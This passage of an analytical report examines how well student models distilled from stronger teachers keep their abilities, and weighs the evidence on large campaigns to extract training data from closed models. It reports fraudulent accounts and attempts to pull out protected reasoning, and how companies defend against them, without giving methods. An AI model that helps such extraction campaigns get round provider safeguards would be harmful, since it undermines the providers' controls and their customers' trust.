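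The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more text, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. F measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher gets better. A better teacher can therefore produce a worse student. With invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.40 might produce a student with a loss of 2.50, while a better teacher, with a loss of 2.20, might produce a student with a loss of 2.55. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect and call it the capacity gap. In their account, it depends on how well each model can learn, which reflects the amount of training as well as size.

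The teacher's size and training don't appear in the formula separately, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The added term is always positive, so the formula can't describe the observed runs in which the student did better than its teacher.

Distillation reduced the training text and computing power a student needed, but with enough text, ordinary training did at least as well. Training a teacher to produce only one student takes more computing power than training the student directly. Distillation therefore looks most attractive when the teacher already exists, as it does for someone copying a model. However, most people who copy a closed model would fine-tune an already trained student on the teacher's written answers, which these experiments don't cover.

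### Can a teacher be too strong?

The best-known evidence of a capacity gap in fine-tuning on written reasoning comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 math problems and compared long, reflective traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from an ordinary 32B model. They also compared a 72B teacher with a 3B teacher. For each comparison, the table gives the difference in the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five math tests, in points.

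| Student | Long traces minus short | 72B teacher minus 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. Four Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, because only the 0.5B student clearly did better with the small teacher. Two of the five tests have 40 questions or fewer, so differences of about a point mean little.

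Prior knowledge seems to matter as well as size. A 1.5B student specialized in math had much less trouble with long traces than a general 1.5B model. Mixing long and short traces also helped. The 3B student averaged 45.9 after training on one long trace for every four short ones, compared with 40.3 after training on only long traces and 43.4 on only short ones.

In April 2026, Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published data and added a comparison that the original study lacked, the students' scores before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, so the mixture may have helped mainly by doing less harm. They also object that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which isolates the effect of the traces but removes a strong teacher's practical advantage of solving more problems. Some of the students were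 also larger than their teachers, which is rare in practice.

For their own test, they chose 15 puzzle-like tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Distillation now usually helped. Among the tasks where it did, they found signs that the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students in eight of eleven when comparing a 14B teacher with a 72B one, but in only two of ten when comparing short traces with long ones. This nearly reverses the earlier pattern, in which long traces caused most of the trouble. When the teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better.

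Eight out of eleven is not rare, so the study doesn't show that the capacity gap is unimportant. Most results also come from single runs on about 100 questions per task. The evidence for strong teachers comes mainly from two tasks, where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. When the researchers used the same number of examples from each teacher, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a strong teacher's traces can be harder for a small student to learn from, but the student can still do better with that teacher because it gets more correct traces.

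In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether students can follow a teacher's reasoning. They showed each student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and had it complete the rest. Across 1,000 solutions, the 0.6B student reached the right answer an average of 71.0% of the time, the 1.7B student 85.5% and the 4B student 91.9%. Nearly all the improvement from using a larger student came on solutions that were hard for the smallest student to continue.

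Anyone who has the teacher's weights can also adapt the teacher to the student. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3B teacher to write solutions that were both correct and close to what its 0.5B student might produce. The teacher's average score rose only from 67.9 to 69.4, but the student averaged 45.5 after learning from it, compared with 39.2 after learning from the unmodified teacher. This suggests that how well a teacher's output suits the student matters separately from the teacher's strength.

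These remedies address a problem that appears mostly in very small students. In Li, Yue and colleagues' tests, it had disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and many freely available models are larger than that. The problem could reappear with a closed frontier model as the teacher, because that model is probably further ahead of such students than any teacher in these experiments was. But the teacher's strength alone is unlikely to prevent a reasonably large student from learning from it.

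## How close do students come to their teachers?

The best-documented students with 14 to 70 billion weights keep 73% to 91% of their teacher's score on hard math, science and programming tests. The smallest student from the same teacher, with 1.5 billion weights, keeps 19% to 36%. Students come closest to their teachers when a general method can solve the problem, and fall further behind when it requires facts or everyday judgment. On longer programming jobs, one well-measured student solved about 70% as many tasks as its teacher.

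### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with six students, which were Qwen and Llama models it had fine-tuned on 800,000 of R1's outputs. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, though it says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that adding it could have raised their scores substantially. The table gives each score, with retention in parentheses. Retention on GPQA Diamond is corrected for guessing.

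| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama-70B student | 70.0 (88%) | 65.2 (86%) | 57.5 (87%) |
| Qwen-32B student | 72.6 (91%) | 62.1 (80%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Qwen-14B student | 69.7 (87%) | 59.1 (73%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| Llama-8B student | 50.4 (63%) | 49.0 (52%) | 39.6 (60%) |
| Qwen-7B student | 55.5 (70%) | 49.1 (52%) | 37.6 (57%) |
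| Qwen-1.5B student | 28.9 (36%) | 33.8 (19%) | 16.9 (26%) |

The 14B student has about 2% of R1's weights, yet it keeps most of R1's score on all three tests. Scores fall quickly below 14B. Going from 14B to 70B adds almost nothing on AIME but 6 points on GPQA Diamond, probably because that test covers science and requires facts as well as reasoning.

Retention also depends heavily on how hard the test is. The 1.5B student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 (83.9% against 97.3%), but only 36% on AIME. DeepSeek points out that this student beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at math; those two models scored 9.3% and 16.0% on AIME. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, nearly twice the student's score.

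Much of the math gap disappears when a student can try many times. If the 7B student attempts each AIME problem 64 times and submits its most common answer, its score rises from 55.5% to 83.3%. The same method raises R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, only one problem out of 30 ahead of the student. The 7B student can usually find the right answer but often misses it in a single attempt, which fits the earlier finding that small students mostly lack reliability on problems they can sometimes solve.

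R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so 64 attempts by a 7B model take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one answer from R1, if the traces are equally long. Voting also requires software that can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers but hard for programs or essays.

### How much did the teacher add?

DeepSeek's paper doesn't give the students' scores before distillation, so the usual gap closed can't be calculated from it. It does include a useful alternative. DeepSeek took the same 32B Qwen base model and trained it for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning and no teacher. Using that model as the baseline gives these figures:

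| Test | 32B, no teacher | 32B student | R1 | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

This baseline is stricter than an untrained one because the model had already learned to reason on its own. Training on R1's outputs still closed most of the remaining gap in math and programming, but less than half of it in science.

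But the result depends on how good the reinforcement learning was. In Liu and colleagues' tests before quantization, QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained mainly with reinforcement learning, averaged 3.5 points more than R1's 32B student. A developer with a better training recipe could apparently match that student at this size without distilling from R1. DeepSeek's comparison is stronger evidence that distillation takes little compute to reach a given score than that distillation is the only way to reach it.

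### Newer students

Qwen also distills its smaller models from larger ones, and has improved considerably on R1's students. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen's 4B and 8B models with R1's 14B and 32B students, and reports that the small models outperform larger baselines. These comparisons measure how capable the students are, but not how much of that capability came from the teacher.

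The training method accounts for some of the progress. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the relevant figures. Qwen's developers reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with on-policy distillation, at a far lower cost than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned an 8B base model on 400,000 prompts answered by the teacher, which brought it to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score.

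The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), published half a year after the first Qwen3 report, shows how quickly students of a given size improved. These are scores on AIME 2025 with reasoning switched on:

| Size | Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B / 2B | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| 4B | 65.6 | 74.5 |
| 8B | 67.3 | 80.3 |

The 8B model gained 13 points and the smallest only 2, so better training seems to help less when the student is very small. Qwen3-VL models also accept images, which AIME doesn't test. An updated text-only 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, scored 81.3% on AIME 2025, overtaking R1 in math within the year; DeepSeek reports 75% for R1. The lead may be slightly inflated, because the problems came out after R1's training but before Qwen released the updated model, whose training text could have included them.

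As of late 2026, R1 and its students are well behind current models. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and its best student 65.2%, while Qwen reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8 27B and Moonshot reports 93.5% for Kimi K3. High retention therefore doesn't show that a student is strong by current standards.

### A coding agent and its teacher

Real programming takes many steps, unlike contest problems, which take one answer. SWE-bench Verified tests this kind of work with 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the model has to find and change the right code so that the project's tests pass.

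In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained a student for this kind of work. They made 50,000 practice tasks by putting bugs into 128 other Python projects. They then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8,686 of the tasks, using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search, edit and run code. Claude succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. The team kept at most three successful runs per task, 5,016 in total, and fine-tuned a 32B Qwen programming model on them to produce SWE-agent-LM-32B.

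On SWE-bench Verified, the student solved 40.2% of the tasks and Claude solved 58.2% using the same program, so the student retained 69% of Claude's score. Yang and colleagues report that training added 33.4 points, so the undistilled model must have solved about 6.8%, and the student closed 65% of the gap. This is close to the retention figure because the undistilled model's score was near zero. With 500 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 18-point difference. A 7B student trained on about 2,000 runs solved only 15.2%.

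The gap was smaller when the teacher was weaker, so high retention can mean that the teacher was weak. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the 32B model on just 500 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The student solved 28.2% of the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% and GPT-4o solved 23.0% with the same program. It therefore kept 84% of the better teacher's score and beat the other teacher. One likely reason is that it learned only from successful runs, which are better on average than the teachers' usual work.

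Later work has achieved higher scores with a model of about the same size. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on a large set of tasks taken from real projects raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This is higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58.2% but lower than the 77.2% listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also found, in a controlled comparison, that SWE-smith's tasks were slightly less useful for training than a much smaller set built from real problem reports. Some of SWE-agent-LM-32B's shortfall may therefore come from training on artificial bugs rather than from a limit on what a 32B student can learn.

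Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, looked at how similarly this student and its teacher work. The study reduced the runs of ten coding agents to sequences of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test. It then compared how often each agent used each action or common combination, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

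Here p and q are the two agents' distributions of actions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The divergence between the student and teacher was 0.25, the lowest of any pair. Different generations of one model family averaged about 0.52, and the same model running in two different programs about 0.53. The teacher and student share a habit that sets them apart from other agents: they create a new file and immediately run a test. The student's actions are less varied than the teacher's, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower.

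The study included no runs by the undistilled Qwen model, so it can't show how much of the resemblance came from training on Claude's runs. Still, 0.25 is low enough to suggest that the student picked up many of Claude's working habits, though those habits evidently weren't enough for it to solve the same share of tasks. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure might help, but a difference of about 1 percentage point is weak support. Knowing where to look for a bug and what change would fix it probably matters more.

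### Ability or only style?

Since the first imitations of ChatGPT, people have suspected that students copy the surface of their teachers' answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that imitation improved an open model's style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factuality, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing this difference. The paper therefore argued that developers would gain more from improving the underlying model than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

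R1's students show that this conclusion no longer holds for reasoning. A student can't solve AIME problems or write programs that pass their tests by copying style alone. The difference probably comes from training on full reasoning traces instead of short chat answers, and from starting with much better models. The older advice about the underlying model still holds. With the same teacher and the same 800,000 samples, the 1.5B student scored 28.9% on AIME and the 32B student scored 72.6%.

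Students may also have learned the kinds of problem in the benchmarks without learning to reason more generally. AIME 2025 can partly test this because its problems are newer than R1 and its students. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports a score of 22.5% for the 1.5B student. That is 30% of R1's 75%, slightly below the 36% the student retained on AIME 2024. The same study measured a lower MATH-500 score than DeepSeek did (75.2% instead of 83.9%), so stricter test conditions could explain the whole decline. There is no sign that the student's ability disappeared on new problems.

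Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1, its students and undistilled models of the same sizes on tasks from psychology experiments. (The title contrasts two Chinese sayings, one about a man who forgets how to walk while imitating others and one about a student who surpasses the teacher.) Most of the tasks are far from contest math and programming. Averaged over the six students, the scores on three of them were:

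| Task | Undistilled | Students | R1 | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syllogisms | 83.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 78% |
| Relations between items | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 55% |
| Everyday causes | 64.8 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 10% |

The students improved at formal deduction, which resembles what they practiced, but hardly improved at judging what caused an everyday event. The 10% gain there comes entirely from the 1.5B student, which rose from 31.9% to 47.2%. The other five scored slightly below their baselines on average. Three of them lost 0.7 to 3.4 points, which isn't good evidence of harm because it amounts to at most five of the 144 answers for each student.

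Hu and colleagues mainly studied effort, which they measured by the length of a model's reasoning and compared with the time people took on the same problems. For R1, the average correlation was 0.64, so it generally wrote more on problems that people found hard. The correlation was 0.53 for the undistilled models and only 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students imitate long reasoning without learning when it is needed. They suggest that reinforcement learning taught R1 which steps lead to right answers, while fine-tuning gives every token of a trace equal weight.

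The result is plausible, but it concerns efficiency more than ability. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per right answer as the undistilled models, but their average accuracy over all the tasks rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. Hu and colleagues also say that the students lengthen their reasoning by this factor whatever the problem's difficulty, but their evidence is a line fitted to six pairs of models, which can't show what happens from one problem to the next. The baselines are instruction-tuned relatives of the students, not necessarily the versions that DeepSeek fine-tuned, so some of the lost correlation may have been missing before distillation.

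*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) shows a split between form and substance within a single task. Chaganti trained a 0.6B Qwen3 model on 401 news articles summarized and labeled by an 8B model, itself distilled from R1. According to three judge models, the 0.6B student closed 58% of the gap with its teacher in summary quality. It closed 92% of the gap for appropriate length, but only 12% for faithfulness to the article. It was more likely to make things up when an article contained little information.

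Some of that 58% didn't require distillation. Giving the untrained model two or three examples in the prompt brought it within 4.9 points of the trained one. The finding about articles with little information is uncertain because the test included only 22 of them. But it makes sense that faithfulness improved less than length. A student can learn how long a summary should be from a few hundred examples, but it has to check each statement against the article every time it summarizes a new one.

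### Quantized or distilled, at the same size?

Someone who wants a smaller copy of R1 can quantize the whole model or use one of its students. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) tested both in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*. R1 at 1.58 bits per weight takes up about 133 GB, close to the 140 GB of the 70B student at 16 bits. FOLIO is a test of formal logic, and Temporal Sequences is a test of working out when an event could have happened. Each MuSiQue question requires several facts, which the models had to recall without looking anything up. The sizes in the table are calculated from the nominal numbers of weights and bits.

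| Copy | Size | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 original | 671 GB | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 17.0 |
| R1, 2.51 bits | 211 GB | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| R1, 1.73 bits | 145 GB | 66.7 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 15.0 |
| R1, 1.58 bits | 133 GB | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 14.0 |
| 70B student, 16 bits | 140 GB | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 13.3 |
| 70B student, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 35 GB | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 10.3 |
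| 32B student, 16 bits | 64 GB | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 2.7 |

At about 140 GB, the distilled student and quantized R1 are nearly tied. The student does slightly better on the logic tests, while quantized R1 does slightly better on AIME and on recalling facts. These differences could all be due to chance, because Zhang and colleagues ran the R1 versions only once and AIME has only 30 problems. Distillation and quantization have both improved since early 2025, so the tie may not hold for newer models.

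Quantizing the 70B student from 16 bits to 4 cuts its size to a quarter, and it still reasons about as well as R1 at 1.58 bits. The smallest copy that reasons well therefore comes from distilling first and quantizing afterward.

The 32B student matches the larger copies on reasoning but recalls far fewer facts, scoring only 2.7% on MuSiQue, where the 7B and 8B students score zero. The scores suggest a test of about 100 questions, so the difference between 17.0% and 13.3% could easily be chance, but the drop to 2.7% could not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation harms knowledge more than reasoning, and they recommend quantization for tasks that depend on recall.

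Distillation may not have reduced the students' knowledge, though. They probably learned most of their facts in their original training, before distillation, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the undistilled models on MuSiQue. The large difference between the 70B Llama student and the 32B Qwen student could partly reflect differences in the two companies' training data. A safer conclusion is that a small student doesn't acquire R1's knowledge along with its reasoning.

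The same trade-off appears among the students. The 32B student at 3 bits takes up about as much space as the 7B student at 16 bits. The 32B copy averaged 72.5 to 78.6 on the three reasoning tests, depending on the quantization method, while the 7B student averaged 66.8. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for the same sizes on LiveCodeBench.

Studies of models trained at low precision also favor more weights with fewer bits each. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that, for a fixed amount of memory, it is best to use the lowest precision at which the model stays stable and fill the saved space with more weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best precision for a given amount of memory falls as the amount of training grows. Neither result comes from distilled models, and both assume much more training than most people's quick conversions involve. With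 less training, a 2-bit copy can perform worse than a smaller model at 4 bits, as the Qwen3 results above showed.

Below a certain size, quantizing the original is no longer practical. Fitting R1 into the 35 GB that the 4-bit 70B student takes up would mean storing it at about 0.4 bits per weight, far below the 1.58 bits at which it was already losing ability.

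## How much can outsiders copy from a closed model's answers?

Outsiders can train a strong student on a closed model's answers, but nobody has publicly measured how much any company has gained this way. American developers accuse several Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale. They give counts of requests, accounts and tokens, but the evidence about how much those requests improved the students is mostly indirect.

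### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports. Eleven days later came numbers, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. It accused a fourth, Alibaba, in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by a US think tank, collects the counts:

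| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has a stake in the allegations, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips.

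In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies, the four above plus StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. It lists the closed models that several of the companies used and the skills they wanted, but gives no test scores to support that judgment. Some of its dates also conflict with model release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek took training data for R1 and V3 from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of that year. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain some of the other models listed.

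At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the company withholds from the final answer. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

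*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about its supply of graphics processors. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the distillation charge in 2025, when replying to reviewers of its R1 paper. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though the base model's training data included web pages with AI-written text.

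### From exchanges to training data

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, estimates that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. His estimate appears in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that R1's whole fine-tuning set contained 6.4 billion tokens.

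A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's own fine-tuning set, so CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that even a third would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude". The three companies also took very unequal amounts. If their exchanges were equally long on average, DeepSeek took between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, and MiniMax took between 120 and 325 billion.

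Amounts like these could make a difference. Yang and colleagues built a fairly good coding agent from 5,016 of Claude's successful runs, and R1's six students learned from 800,000 of its outputs. But one training example can take many exchanges. If an agent needs 50 exchanges to finish a programming task, 13 million exchanges cover 260,000 tasks, and a careful developer discards the failures. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, attributes a student's capability partly to the number of outputs and partly to the computing power available for training it.

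### How much of the gain came from the teacher?

The case for a large share starts with the companies' behavior. CNAS argues that skilled firms in a highly competitive market would not put this much effort into something that didn't help them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may need a teacher model more.

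A closed model can help train a student model in ways that are hard to see from outside. Developers can use the closed model to write practice tasks, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A company that runs its own reinforcement learning may therefore still depend on someone else's model.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That is higher than the 77.2% listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model a year earlier. Without the student's score before distillation, though, it isn't possible to calculate how much of the gap between it and Opus 4.8 was closed.

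Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary—factor" in how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones, though she accepts that there is strong evidence they use it (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner, 2026). Distillation can only be one part of a longer training process, where it mostly supplies training data. Toner rates several other factors as at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. The testimony dates from April 2026, before the accusation against Alibaba and the agencies' advisory.

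Results from earlier sections support Toner on some points. QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained mainly with reinforcement learning, scored higher than the model of the same size distilled from R1. A model's factual knowledge depends mostly on its size and its original training on trillions of tokens, so a few hundred billion tokens of answers about code and reasoning can't have supplied most of it.

Kimi K3 is the most debated case. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and the government tests described below. Six weeks is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training, though those stages matter a lot for reasoning and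 coding. K3 also beat Fable 5 in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which would be unlikely if K3 had only imitated it.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "share of the gain" means. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test. The company's own further training alone would raise the score to 65, the teacher's data alone to 70, and both together to 75.

| Order of counting | Credited to the teacher | Share of the 35-point gain |
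| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's data first | 70 − 40 = 30 points | 86% |
| Teacher's data last | 75 − 65 = 10 points | 29% |

The teacher's data can supply most of the gain, even if the company would have made most of it without that data. The second row is the relevant one for judging what blocking distillation would achieve, at least if the company has its own training methods ready.

CNAS describes how to measure the effect of distillation: train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside analysts lack the base model, the company's own data and the distilled data. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Until someone with access runs the experiment, the most likely interpretation is that distillation speeds up the later stages of training, particularly for coding agents, and helps much less with the rest. The published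 evidence is too weak to justify the phrase "critical core", but the companies keep distilling, so the benefit is probably not trivial.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The accused companies make many of the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones therefore gives a rough idea of how close the companies have come to matching closed models by all methods combined.

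Several groups express the gap as the number of months since a closed model reached the same level. They include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), Epoch AI, and two independent analyses, *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's combined measure | about 8 months |
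| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis' index | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The first two rows describe the same model, so the choice of tests can change the result almost fourfold. One possible reason, shown in the last two rows, is that the gap is nearly twice as wide on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones.

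A student trained on a teacher's answers to benchmark-like questions would show this pattern, but so would a model trained on such questions without a teacher, or one whose training text happened to include the public questions. The private tests may also cover different skills. The result is good evidence that public scores overstate open-weight models' abilities, but we can't infer much from it about where those abilities came from. CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from comparing subjects. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, which is equally consistent with distillation and with ordinary business priorities.

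The gap can be much larger in computer attack skills than in overall benchmark scores. On Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, K3 scores 158 and Fable 5 scores 163, a smaller gap than the recent average of 8 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the most capable US models on two harder tests. The first required working attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the leading US models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached step 28.5.

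The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness here. That makes sense if closed models refuse to demonstrate attacks, because their answers then contain few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have trained less on the subject. Either explanation would leave a model with an unusually weak area that its strong general score would hide.

The US lead over China hasn't closely followed the reported volume of distillation. SCSP's reading of Epoch's data puts the lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points in November 2025. The largest campaign in Anthropic's count, Alibaba's, ran from April to June 2026, long after the lead had been at its narrowest. This is weak evidence that distillation does little, since the lead might have grown further without it, but it is better evidence that distillation on this scale is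 not enough by itself for a company to match the models it copies.

Distillation also involves a delay, because a student model can't learn from a teacher until the teacher exists. Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert adds that developers of closed models may be able to apply reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. Outsiders can't collect that feedback by asking the model questions.

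### Do defenses reduce what a student learns?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave an early estimate that new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The estimate refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

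These figures measure how much distillers can collect, and a student model's score may not fall in proportion. If a company were extracting 200 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave it 20 billion, about three times R1's fine-tuning set. A 99% cut would leave 2 billion, about a third of that set, so the two ends of Anthropic's range could have quite different effects. The estimate also covers only extraction that Anthropic detects, and a company that finds Claude too well protected can switch to a model with weaker defenses.

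Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much hidden reasoning is worth to a student. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing the full reasoning with summaries lowered the student's score on 500 tasks from 80.4% to 71.8%. That difference is too large to be chance, but the student trained on summaries was still strong. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* covered cybersecurity. The students started from the same base model, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), and those trained on exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries. O'Shei notes that the advantage remained after light reinforcement learning. A serious developer would do much more reinforcement learning, and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defenses that look effective right after distillation stop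 working after further training.

A convincing test would train one base model three times, once with no teacher data, once with the data a distiller could collect before the defenses, and once with the data a distiller can collect now. Each version would then go through the same full reinforcement learning and take private tests. If the three versions scored 50, 70 and 65, the defenses would have removed 5 of the 20 points that the teacher used to add, or 25% of the benefit, regardless of how much they reduced the amount of data collected.

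The defenses also have drawbacks. According to 许, Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. O’Shei objects that hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to notice when an agent is going wrong, and Toner warns that stricter detection will flag some legitimate use.

A wider gap on private tests over the next year might mean the defenses are working, but faster progress by the closed developers would also widen the gap. Any effect of the defenses may take time to appear, because the companies can keep training on the answers they have already collected.

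## Does hazardous knowledge survive in the copies?

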